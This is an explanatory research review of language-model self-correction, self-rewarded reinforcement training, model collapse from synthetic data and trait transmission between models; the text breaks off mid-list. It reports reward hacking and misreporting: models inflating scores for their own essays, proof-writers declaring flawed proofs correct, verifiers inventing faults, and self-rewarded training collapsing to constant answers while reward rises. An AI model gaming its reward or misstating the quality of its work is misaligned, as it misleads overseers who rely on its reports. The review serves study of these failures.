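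A model can also revise too readily. In the word game Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to help a partner pick out certain words, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and scored lower as a result.

Stav and colleagues compared a single answer with an answer that the model then revised. Revision takes two or three times as many calls to the model. They did not test whether a majority vote with the same number of calls would do as well, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation rather than from the model detecting its errors.

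Self-critique can fail even when answers are easy to check. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested one round of each of four existing critique methods on several models, including the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. One task was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Anyone can check a solution in seconds, but one popular method lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 85% to 52%. Another lowered o3-mini's from 87% to zero, which suggests a problem with the format of the answers more than with the arithmetic.

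Wan and colleagues had models restate a problem's variables and rules before trying it again, which is more like a better-prepared second attempt than a check of the first answer. Average accuracy across five tasks rose from 73% to 78% for o3-mini and from 69% to 72% for DeepSeek-R1.

### The blind spot for a model's own errors

Sometimes a model knows enough to correct a mistake but doesn't do so when the mistake is in its own text. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical mistakes either in a user's message or in the model's own reply. If a user writes that 1 + 1 is 3, a model will usually point out the error. If the model's reply already says so, the same model may simply stop there. Tsui measures the difference as

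blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

The average blind spot across 14 openly available models without reasoning training was 64.5%. If a model with a blind spot of that size recovered from 80 out of 100 mistakes in a user's message, it would recover from only about 28 of the same mistakes in its own reply.

Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could often correct the mistake once something prompted them to reconsider. Tsui attributes the problem to training data. The example conversations that developers use to train ordinary chat models mostly show polished answers and typically contain no words such as "wait" or "hold on", while text written by reasoning models contains dozens of them. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples of such reasoning text reduced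 its blind spot by 76%, and the reasoning models Tsui tested had little or no blind spot.

The 64.5% figure comes from planted mistakes, many of them easy to spot. Tsui also took errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them as if a user had made them. The models caught only 4.3–10.8% of these errors. They may have lacked the knowledge to recognize the rest.

*Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends having a model review its work in a new session, where the work appears to come from someone else. That should help with errors the model can recognise. Tsui's figures for natural errors suggest that the change of role alone might help only modestly.

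*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports that a model's internal confidence signal predicts which errors it can correct, although its outward behaviour does not. It also suggests that reasoning models may have learned to act on this signal, but this is still a hypothesis.

### Revisions that change only the wording or the score

DeVilling interprets the *Mirror Loop* experiment as showing that a model that keeps revising can appear to make progress when it is only rewording. In the experiment, three small models rewrote less and less as they criticised their own answers. It covered 144 sequences on arithmetic, coding, explanation and reflection, half of which included a single outside check.

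Without that verification, the amount of rewriting fell by 84% for Claude 3 Haiku, 59% for GPT-4o-mini and only 37% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Many individual sequences kept changing. Only 9 of the 24 GPT-4o-mini sequences without verification met the study's criterion for levelling off.

These figures measure wording, not correctness. A writer who has finished a good answer also stops editing, so how to interpret the figures depends on whether the answers were right. DeVilling gives no accuracy figures for arithmetic and code, with or without outside verification, and the explanation and reflection tasks have no single right answer.

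In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) compared revisions with an independent judgement of quality. They had GPT-3.5 revise 23 college application essays over five rounds, acting as both author and judge. The judge scored each draft from 1 to 10 and gave advice, which the author followed in the next rewrite. People with a background in the humanities scored the drafts separately using the same criteria, without seeing earlier versions.

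The model's scores for its own drafts rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The two sets of scores agreed well only on grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, the human scores either stopped improving after one round or rose and then fell.

Pan and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 score single drafts without seeing the conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human ones, so a general bias toward machine-written essays can't explain the inflated scores. The inflation was worst when author and judge could see the same history, and it was no longer statistically significant when they saw different numbers of earlier drafts. GPT-4 also gave inflated scores, but the human scores for its essays were rising by the end. Larger models may therefore be less prone to this, though the study tested only two models.

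### When checking is easier than producing

One way a model could recognise an error it has just made is by doing further computation. Finding two whole numbers that multiply to 8,633 takes a lot of trial and error, but checking whether 89 × 97 works takes one multiplication. A model that guesses a pair of factors and then multiplies them can discover that its guess was wrong without any information from outside. DeVilling overlooks this in arguing that a model cannot learn anything by reflecting without new evidence.

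Researchers call this difference the generation–verification gap. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) divides it into computational, factual and aesthetic gaps, which differ in how far a model can rely on its own checks.

Computational gaps occur in problems like factorisation and satisfiability, and often in long arguments. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) explains that writing a proof means finding a chain of deductions from the starting point to the conclusion, while checking it only means testing whether each deduction is valid.

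*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports evidence for this gap in advanced mathematics. Three models judged individual steps of their own solutions, and each judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. However, a model that gets 70% of its steps right would also judge 70% correctly if it approved every step. The result shows that the models did better than this, but it doesn't show that they could find most of the errors.

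A model can recognise a fact as correct before it can recall it. Davidson and colleagues trained eight openly available models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it unprompted. When they were then trained on unrelated material, they kept the ability to confirm it for longer than the ability to produce it. But after training replaced a fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer to open questions and still confirmed the old one as correct. Such a model could approve its own outdated statement.

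A model that never learned a fact cannot supply it by checking its own answers, according to *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of feedback methods.

Aesthetic gaps concern qualities such as good writing. People can recognise a great novel without being able to write one, and language models can prefer a stronger model's output to their own without being able to match it. But nobody can measure such quality objectively, so misjudgements are hard to detect, as the essay experiment showed. Judging whether an agent did what its user really wanted is often more like judging writing than checking a factorisation.

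### Models trained to check their work

The strongest evidence that models can correct themselves comes from models trained to do so. Reasoning models often stop partway through a solution, question an earlier step and go back. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes corrections that follow a visible contradiction or failed check from those made when nothing has obviously gone wrong. The second kind was largely absent in ordinary models but appeared consistently in reasoning models. This kind matters because many wrong solutions never produce a visible contradiction.

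Reasoning models rarely change an answer once they have reached it. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,427 solutions to mathematical problems from each of eight reasoning models, focusing on the text after the first complete answer, where models typically go over the problem again. More than 90% of these reflections confirmed the existing answer, and for most models under 2% corrected a wrong one. The reflections took up 17–48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4–3.5 percentage points.

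Kang and colleagues did not count corrections that a model made before its first complete answer, so their results don't rule out useful checking before that point. They also found that training on text with more reflections raised accuracy by about 4 points, and almost all of the gain came from better first answers. Readers should not count three double-checks by a model as three pieces of evidence for its answer.

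*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) describes a model that writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language, and shows how much training can improve self-checking. The researchers first found that when they asked their proof-writing model to produce a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even when a separate verifier could easily find flaws.

Shao and colleagues had trained the verifier on proofs that mathematical experts had scored, giving 1 to a complete proof, 0.5 to one with minor errors and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one. The verifier earned a higher reward the closer its score came to the expert's. It could therefore earn a high reward by giving a bad proof the correct low score, even if it invented the faults it described. So they trained another model, also on expert scores, to judge whether those faults were real.

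They then trained the proof writer to assess itself honestly, using a reward that was essentially

reward = 0.76 × score of the proof + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment

A model earns 0 if it writes a worthless proof and rates it perfect, up to 0.24 if it rates the worthless proof as worthless and correctly explains why, and 1 if it writes a complete proof and assesses it accurately. Its best strategy is therefore to find and fix any faults before submitting.

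The finished model could improve its proofs over as many as eight attempts, guided by its own assessments. Shao and colleagues measured this improvement with their own verifier, which had also supplied the reward in training, so the measurement is not independent evidence. Human experts marked the final proofs for the competition problems, so those results do provide independent evidence. In the most intensive setting, one model wrote 64 candidate proofs for each problem, checked each 64 times and refined the best for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. On problems it did not fully solve, it could usually identify the real faults in its proofs.

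The model received no outside information while working on these problems, so a closed loop can produce and check difficult mathematics. But the model learned to check partly from experts' scores during training. Software proof checkers don't rely on a model's judgement, but they need the proof in a formal language. In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced human labels for new proofs with labels the models produced by repeatedly checking the proofs and one another's criticisms. In the researchers' quality checks, these labels agreed well with expert judgement.

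## Training a model on rewards it gives itself

Some researchers have gone further than DeepSeekMath-V2's developers and trained models without any correct answers, using a reward computed entirely from the model's own output.

Researchers train models this way because correct answers are expensive: someone has to write or check each one, and harder problems need rarer experts. The supply of answers may also run out. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) points out that reliable labels become increasingly hard to get once a model matches the experts in a field. Compilers and proof checkers can supply rewards without human labels, but only for work that software can test.

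### Rewarding the most common answer

The best-known method is majority voting. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, call their version self-rewarded training. Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes 32 solutions to each of 16 problems.
2. For each problem, software takes the most common final answer as correct.
3. Each solution earns 1 if it ends in that answer and 0 if it doesn't.
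4. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the rewarded solutions more likely.

The updated model then starts the next round with new problems. Suppose that 20 of the 32 solutions to a problem end in 142, eight end in 0 and four end in 33. The 20 solutions earn the reward whether or not 142 is correct. If all 32 agree, the problem has almost no further effect on the weights, because the algorithm learns from differences in reward between solutions.

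The method relies on the majority answer being right more often than a single attempt, as it was for GPT-3.5 on school maths problems. Training on majority answers might therefore teach a model to do in one attempt what used to take many.

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion weights, on three sets of problems and tested it on contest problems not in those sets. At its best, self-rewarded training roughly doubled the model's accuracy. On two of the training sets, it worked about as well as training on the true answers. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, it reached 75% of the performance that true answers produced.

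The DAPO run peaked after about 400 to 600 steps (a step is one update of the weights) and then got much worse, while a run with true answers kept improving. The self-given reward jumped just as accuracy collapsed, so anyone watching only the reward would have thought the training was going better than ever. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every problem with incoherent text and the answer 1. For example, its whole response to a question about perfect squares was the word "espionage", a dash and a 1.

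A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO. (Researchers use "model collapse" for a different problem as well, the loss of variety in models trained on model-written text.)

### Why a constant answer earns full marks

The reward measures only agreement among the model's solutions. If a share p of the solutions to a problem give the majority answer, the average reward for that problem is p, which reaches its maximum of 1 when every solution gives the same answer. A model that solved every problem correctly would earn this maximum, but so would a model that answered "1" to every problem. On hard problems, giving the same answer every time is much easier to learn than solving them correctly.

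*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of this shortcut. A model trained by majority vote simplified a fraction correctly, calculated that 109 + 33 = 142, and then gave 0 as its final answer. The vote counts only final answers, so the correct working did not affect the reward. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) bases the reward on intermediate steps instead, because the steps of correct solutions tend to point towards their own final answer early and consistently. That should reduce the reward for giving a constant answer, but the reward still comes entirely from the model.

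He and colleagues compared five self-derived rewards by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO. All five raised accuracy at first and lowered it later, but they failed in different ways:

| Reward | What earns a high score | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Final answers that agree | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Strong preferences among possible next words | Gradual decline |
| Probability | A high probability for the whole response | Very short responses |
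| Token-level entropy | Low uncertainty at each word | Repetition |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability per word | Repetition |

The responses are short because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its words. If each word has a probability of 0.9, a two-word response scores 0.81 and a 20-word response scores 0.12.

He and colleagues also varied the training settings, which changed when the collapse happened but almost never prevented it. Even with the most stable combination of settings, the collapse happened at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the problems. They conclude that the collapse may reflect a fundamental limitation rather than an engineering problem.

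How soon training collapsed also depended on the starting model. With majority voting, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, while a small Qwen model that had already learned from a reasoning model's text did not collapse during the run. He et al. suggest using the time to collapse as a low-compute way to choose a base model. Among seven models, those that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training on true answers.

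### How voting sharpens a preference

Voting makes a model more certain of the answer it already favours, an effect called sharpening. He and colleagues describe it with a formula. Let p be the majority answer's share of the model's responses to one problem, and let β be the strength of a penalty for moving away from the previous round's model. The largest share the majority answer can reach in the next round is

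p(max) = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

The reward multiplies the majority answer's share by e^(1/β), and the denominator rescales the shares to add up to 1. With β = 1, the multiplier is about 2.72. A 60% majority becomes 1.63, against 0.40 for all other answers combined, so its share can rise to at most 1.63 / 2.03, or 80%, in one round. If every round reached its limit, the next two would raise the share to 92% and then 97%.

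These figures are the same whether the majority answer is right or wrong. If it is wrong and the right answer starts with a 30% share, that share falls to 15% after one round, 6% after two and 2% after three.

Each round of real training moves only part of the way to the limit. Developers also tend to use a much weaker penalty. Shafayat and colleagues set theirs to 0.001. That would put the limit at almost 100%, so the size of the training steps matters more than the penalty.

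He and colleagues state a theorem that the majority's share converges to 100% if the majority answer never changes and its share rises in every round. Those conditions do not guarantee this, because a share could rise from 60% to 65% to 67.5% and so on without ever passing 70%. The share does converge to 100% if every round reaches the limit in the formula.

To observe sharpening, He and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-weight model on 25 problems, one at a time, using an entropy reward instead of voting. The model's preferred answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training strengthened the initial preference without changing whether it was correct.

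### Why wrong votes can still help

Sharpening alone cannot explain the early gains. In an earlier experiment, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's votes on a mathematics test from 66.4% to 85.2%. If training only strengthened each problem's majority answer, the votes would have stayed the same. When He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which almost all the majority answers were wrong, its accuracy on two other sets of contest problems still improved.

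Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, attribute this to the model using the same weights for every problem. Each update sums the changes computed from all the problems in the batch. At practical batch sizes, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to that problem. The errors from wrong votes pointed in unrelated directions and largely cancelled out, much as a hundred equal pushes in random directions add up to only about 10 times one push, instead of the 100 times they would reach in the same direction.

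In the first batch of one training run, the majority answer was wrong for 76 problems. Wilson and colleagues calculated that the combined update would still improve the model's expected accuracy on 82% of those problems.

The effect of reward errors depends on whether they have something in common. When Wilson and colleagues reversed a random 30% of the correct rewards, the overall direction of the update stayed the same. The direction changed when they reversed the same share according to a rule, penalising the longest correct solutions and rewarding the shortest incorrect ones.

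These measurements compare single updates, so they don't guarantee a good result after hundreds of updates. Training on true answers still gave better final results. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail where the same error, such as a common misconception, affects many problems.

### How many problems can end up with one answer

A tendency to answer 1 is also a shared error, but at the start of training the votes favour different answers on different problems. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how one answer could take over.

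In the simplest version, every problem is a yes-or-no question and the model votes over three samples. Let p be the probability that it answers "yes". A "yes" wins the vote unless the other two samples are both "no", so it earns the reward with probability 1 − (1 − p)². A "no" earns it with probability 1 − p². The difference between the two is 2p − 1, and the average push towards "yes" is

push = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

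The factor p(1 − p) comes from the learning algorithm and shrinks to zero as the model becomes certain. At p = 0.6, the push is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.048, so the probability of "yes" rises towards 1. At p = 0.4, the push is −0.048, so the probability falls towards 0. The push is zero at p = 0.5, but any small deviation grows. The model therefore moves towards certainty in whichever answer it initially favoured, whether or not that answer is true.

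Training on one question also changes the model's answers to other questions. Ding represents this with one shared parameter that moves all answers towards "yes" or all towards "no".

Suppose a model answers "yes" to one question with probability 0.6 and to another with probability 0.4. Training on the two questions pushes their shared parameter equally in opposite directions, so the pushes cancel. If chance variation in the samples then raises the probabilities slightly, to 0.62 and 0.42, the pushes become about +0.057 and −0.039. The shared parameter moves further towards "yes", which raises both probabilities again. If the second probability passes 0.5, training on that question starts to push towards "yes" as well.

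Training counteracts such a shift on questions where the model is already confident. If the two questions start at 0.9 and 0.1 and move to 0.91 and 0.11, the pushes are about +0.067 and −0.076. The negative push is larger, so the shared parameter moves back. Training switches from amplifying the shift to counteracting it at probabilities of about 0.79 and 0.21.

Whether the model collapses therefore depends on which happens first. Either the questions become confident in their separate answers, or the shared bias grows large enough to flip them. With N questions in the training set, each one gets only 1/N of the training, while the shared parameter can move at every step. A larger set keeps the model undecided for longer, which gives the bias more time to grow. Ding estimates the number of questions above which collapse becomes likely:

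N(critical) ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² × ln(F*/F₀))

Here δ is the size of the initial chance bias, λ is how strongly the shared parameter affects each question, F₀ is the push at the start, and F* is the largest possible push, about 0.096. Doubling λ cuts the critical number to roughly a quarter.

In simulations with λ = 0.1 and an initial preference of about 62% on each question, the critical number of questions was about 536. Accuracy stayed near its starting level of 80% with fewer questions. With more, it fell to 50%, no better than guessing, while the reward approached 1.

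He and colleagues had already seen a similar pattern when they trained a language model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, for 600 steps on problem sets of different sizes. Training remained stable on sets of 32 and 128 problems but collapsed on sets of 512 or more. The closeness of 512 to 536 is not evidence for Ding's theory, because Ding chose the value of λ. He and colleagues suggest another explanation, that a model can fit a few problems through small local changes, while a large set forces changes that affect its behaviour everywhere.

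### Testing the theory on a small network

Ding used the simple model to derive the condition under which a shared bias grows. The critical number is an approximation, which the simulations support. Ding then tested the theory on a very small, two-layer Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Its task was to determine whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. Ding did not test a pretrained language model.

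The clearest evidence came from changing the network's design. A version that cancelled out any shift affecting all answers equally collapsed in none of 168 runs. After Ding added a strong shared parameter, the network collapsed in 335 of 336 runs. In a separate, ordinary version, collapse also depended on the number of training problems. At one setting, it collapsed in none of six runs with 16 problems and in all six with 512 or more.

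The theory was much worse at predicting whether a particular network would collapse. Its best predictions, based on measurements before training, were right in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. Almost all the errors were underestimates of the risk, and one network that the theory rated safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. One reason for these errors is that the theory assumes fixed connections between problems, but training changed the connections in some networks.

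Ding also added a reward for balancing the total numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. The network stopped giving the same answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance because its answers followed another pattern unrelated to the task. A developer who checked only for identical answers would miss this kind of collapse.

### Ways to prevent collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170, with their true answers, and used accuracy on these to decide when to stop. Performance on the other tests peaked at nearly the same point. This external check preserves the early gains but does not extend them. It also requires some true answers, which may not exist for problems no expert can solve.

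Another option is to keep the labels constant during training. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote once on every problem and then trained it on the stored results. Training became much more stable and reached similar accuracy. Because the labels do not change with the model, it can no longer earn a high reward by giving the same answer to every problem. However, any problem the original model got wrong keeps its wrong label throughout training.

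Training on only the easiest third of DAPO also avoided collapse over three full passes. This fits Ding's theory, because a model starts out more confident on easy problems. Shafayat and colleagues suggest a simpler reason, that the reward quickly reached about 0.9, so the model had little left to learn from.

*Co-rewarding* tested two ways to make the votes depend less on the model being trained. In the first, another model rephrases each problem, and the vote on each wording sets the reward for answers to the other. This remained stable on one training set but collapsed on an English version of DAPO. In the second, a slowly changing copy of the model, called the teacher, does the voting. The teacher's weights initially move about 1% of the way towards the trained model's at each step, and less and less after that. This version was stable on both sets.

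With a 4-billion-parameter model trained on the DAPO problems, the teacher version scored 91.9% on school maths, compared with 64.1% for ordinary majority voting and 85.1% for training on true answers. On the 2024 AIME, a much harder contest, it scored 14.3%, compared with 20.6% for training on true answers. The teacher slows the feedback but does not remove it, because the teacher gradually absorbs whatever the trained model learns. The published training curves cover only about 300 steps, so a shared error might still take hold in a longer run.

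A model can also judge its own answers directly instead of voting. He and colleagues tried this on number puzzles similar to the Game of 24, where checking an answer is easy. At around 200 training steps, the model's judgements became less accurate as it learned to exploit its own checking. Their accuracy then recovered, and the model's real success rate kept rising throughout. They classify this reward as external, although the same model wrote and judged the answers. The smaller of the two base models they tested succeeded with only one of two wordings of the checking instructions.

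### Training on the test problems themselves

Because self-rewarded training is more stable on small sets of problems, some researchers use it just before a model answers a particular set. The model practises on those problems without seeing the answers. In *CoRE* (2026), majority-vote training of this kind raised accuracy by an average of 20.4 percentage points across 42 combinations of model and test. Neither Shafayat and colleagues nor He and colleagues found collapse when they trained on contests of 30 and 40 problems.

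Stable training can still settle on wrong answers. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two causes of a wrong majority vote. The model's most common answer may be wrong, or it may be right but lose the vote by chance in a particular sample. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, a vote over three samples will still be wrong 35% of the time. Taking more samples reduces the second kind of error but not the first.

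Once wrong answers are the majority, further training can make the correct ones disappear. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines this failure. Some methods therefore guide the training with a limited number of true answers, as *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) describes.

### Could self-reward strengthen harmful behaviour?

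The main experiments used small language models, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, and mostly measured accuracy on problems with one right answer. They did not test whether self-rewarded training gives a model dangerous goals. A collapsed model that answers 1 to everything is useless, but it is easy to notice and poses little threat.

*Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that majority-vote training reinforces whatever behaviour dominates in data added to the training prompts. This could make a model either safer or more harmful, and it also worsened reasoning. According to the paper, even small changes in the mix of prompts could make a system less safe.

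## Training models on text written by earlier models

In self-rewarded training, a model's output returns to the same model, but training data can also pass output to other models. One model writes text, a second learns from it, and the second writes training text for a third. A mistake by the first model can reach the third even if the third model's developers have never used the first.

Developers deliberately train models on text written by earlier models when they have models write training examples, known as synthetic data. They also do so accidentally when they collect webpages that other people's models wrote. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran a detector on 10,000 English-language webpages from July 2026 and found signs of AI authorship on 10%. The share was over a third among pages published after ChatGPT's release in November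 2022. The detector also flagged about 1% of .com pages from 2021, so a few of these results are probably false alarms.

### The original experiment on model collapse

The best-known evidence that this loop can damage models comes from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues' 2024 Nature paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They further trained OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million weights, on Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They trained the next model on this synthetic dataset, which was as large as the original, and repeated the process for nine generations.

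They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Training on the real articles had cut it from 115 to 34. When later generations were trained on none of the original data, performance got worse, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points" in the paper's words. In *Position*, a critical review of this research, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) read the paper's graph as showing a rise that levelled off 12.5–50% above the first model's perplexity. When each generation's training included a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

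Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled paragraph about architecture, while the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue and red tails. Over the generations, the models produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some that it would never have written.

The software searched for highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random, so unusual wording had less chance of surviving. This probably sped up the loss of variety. In later experiments, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) also found that error rose faster when the software sampled more cautiously.

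### Why variety shrinks

A bell curve is the simplest model that can learn from its own output. Each round draws M samples from the current curve and fits a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes those samples most probable. The new mean is the average of the samples, and the new variance (a measure of spread) is their average squared distance from the new mean.

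Samples lie closer to their own average than to the true mean, because the average is the point that minimises their total squared distance. The expected shortfall is 1/M of the current variance, so

expected new variance = (1 − 1/M) × current variance

With 100 samples per round, each round keeps 99% of the variance on average, so about 37% remains after 100 rounds (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). With 10,000 samples per round, about 99% would remain.

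Dividing by M − 1 instead of M corrects this bias, but Shumailov and colleagues proved that the curve still collapses, with its variance shrinking to zero with probability 1. Random rises and falls do not cancel out when they multiply. For example, a 50% fall followed by a 50% rise leaves 75% of the original value. The mean also wanders further and further from its original position because nothing pulls it back.

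Rare material disappears first. Suppose one in 2,000 of the sentences a model writes mentions a certain disease, and the next model learns from 1,000 sentences sampled from that output. There is a 61% chance that none of them mentions the disease. If each model can only repeat what it has seen, no later model in the chain will mention it either.

Sampling error alone would take a very long time to ruin a large language model. If a model can only repeat what it has seen, the expected number of rounds before everything becomes identical grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that, with the amount of text now available, people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. But real models also make errors that more data does not remove, and rare material can disappear long before overall variety does.

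### Keeping the original data

In the bell-curve example, each generation discards all earlier data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared this with keeping the original data and adding each generation's output to it. They trained a series of small language models, with 9 to 125 million weights, on simple children's stories, starting each generation from new random weights.

When new text replaced the old, prediction error rose with each generation for every model they tried. When it accumulated, error stayed level or fell. Accumulating also gives later models more data, so the researchers tried replacing the old text with an equally large, entirely synthetic dataset. Performance still declined, only more slowly, which means that the original text itself was helping. (That text was already synthetic, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the stories. "Real" data in these experiments can just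 mean the data that came first.)

A simple linear model explains why accumulating data limits the error. If each generation's data replaces the last, every round adds as much squared error as training on the original data did. When data accumulates instead, the newest batch makes up only 1/n of the dataset at round n, so its random errors shift the result by 1/n as much and add 1/n² as much squared error. The total never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the squared error from training on the original data alone. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) shows that this limit applies to a wider family of statistical models.

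| Generation | Data replaced | Replaced by a growing synthetic dataset | Data accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Keeping the original data did not prevent every kind of loss. In an experiment with images of faces, error still rose slowly, and the model stopped generating details such as glasses and accessories.

### How much real data is enough?

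Later papers appear to disagree about how much real data is needed to prevent collapse. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Dohmatob and colleagues argue that mixing in real data does not generally prevent it unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. But in *Lost in Retraining* (2025), Marsili and Roudi found that a single outside data point may be enough in a broad class of simple statistical models. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) concludes that, for bell curves, any fixed share of real data prevents collapse. Even a share that falls towards zero is enough if it falls slowly, although learning is slower with less real data.

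Much of the disagreement comes from differing definitions of collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some researchers count any loss of performance compared with training on real data as collapse, while others use the word only for error that grows without limit.

The bell curve shows how both sides can be right. Suppose that 10 of the 100 samples in each round come from the original curve and the other 90 from the latest model. The expected variance then settles at about 95% of its original value. With only one original sample per round, it settles at about 66%. That counts as collapse under the first definition, because the curve has permanently lost a third of its variance, but not under the second, because the variance never approaches zero.

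The size and kind of loss matter more to a developer than what the loss is called. Schaeffer and colleagues think errors are unlikely to grow out of control while real data remains in use, but they expect models to lose some rare material. Such losses could affect minority groups most, and a test of average performance could miss them.

### Synthetic data in current models

Developers now train models on synthetic data at a very large scale. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens. The model's data supplier, DatologyAI, generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic data, mostly by rephrasing webpages. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA used Alibaba's Qwen3 to rewrite webpages into 2.1 trillion tokens of new text.

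Text written by one company's model has already reached another company's model through a third company's dataset. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model for which about 70% of the training data came from NVIDIA's published collections, including the one with pages rewritten by Qwen3.

These models have not visibly collapsed, and synthetic data can clearly help. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that adding synthetic questions and answers raised a model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 30.8 to 41.9. The developers had based the questions on the training portions of public datasets, so part of the gain may have come from practising the format. The models in *It's All Training* (2026) learned entirely from synthetic text. The larger ones trailed a small Qwen model by only 0.7 points on open-ended tasks and 4.7 points on multiple-choice ones, although they did much worse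 on some tests of broad knowledge.

Most of this synthetic text still contains information from people. Rephrasing starts with a human-written page, and the models in *It's All Training* learned from text based on more than 58,000 Wikipedia articles. Neither process is strictly a closed reasoning loop, because outside information enters at every generation.

The source of the information seems to matter. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion weights. Models trained on rephrased webpages showed no degradation, but those trained only on "textbooks" that a model had written from brief prompts predicted real text noticeably worse. Training on a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds ordinary webpages worked best, reaching the same prediction error 5–10 times faster than training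 on webpages alone. The study covered only one generation of models, so it could not detect losses that build up slowly over several generations.

Severe model collapse, in which synthetic text replaces all other training data, has so far been seen only in laboratory experiments. A gradual loss of rare material is more relevant to successor models, and benchmark scores alone can't rule it out.

### How a habit spread through successive models

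Text can also pass on habits that are not errors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example in widely used models. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. The habit was strongest in an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions.

The cause was a reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, the reward gave higher scores to responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin". The use of creature words then spread to responses without that personality. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which rewarded responses contained these words, some of those responses became training examples, and the model became even more likely to use them.

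GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI found many examples containing these words in GPT-5.5's training data. The original reward may also have contributed, because GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone identified the cause. OpenAI does not estimate how much each source mattered.

This is direct evidence that an unintended trait can persist across real successor models. The trait took months to trace, even though anyone could search for the word "goblin". OpenAI eventually removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data.

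### Subliminal learning

In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a preference to another model trained on its output, even when that output seems unrelated to the preference. They called this effect subliminal learning. A word filter cannot catch a trait passed on this way if the text doesn't mention it.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed the same procedure:

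1. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal.
2. The teacher continued lists of three-digit random numbers.
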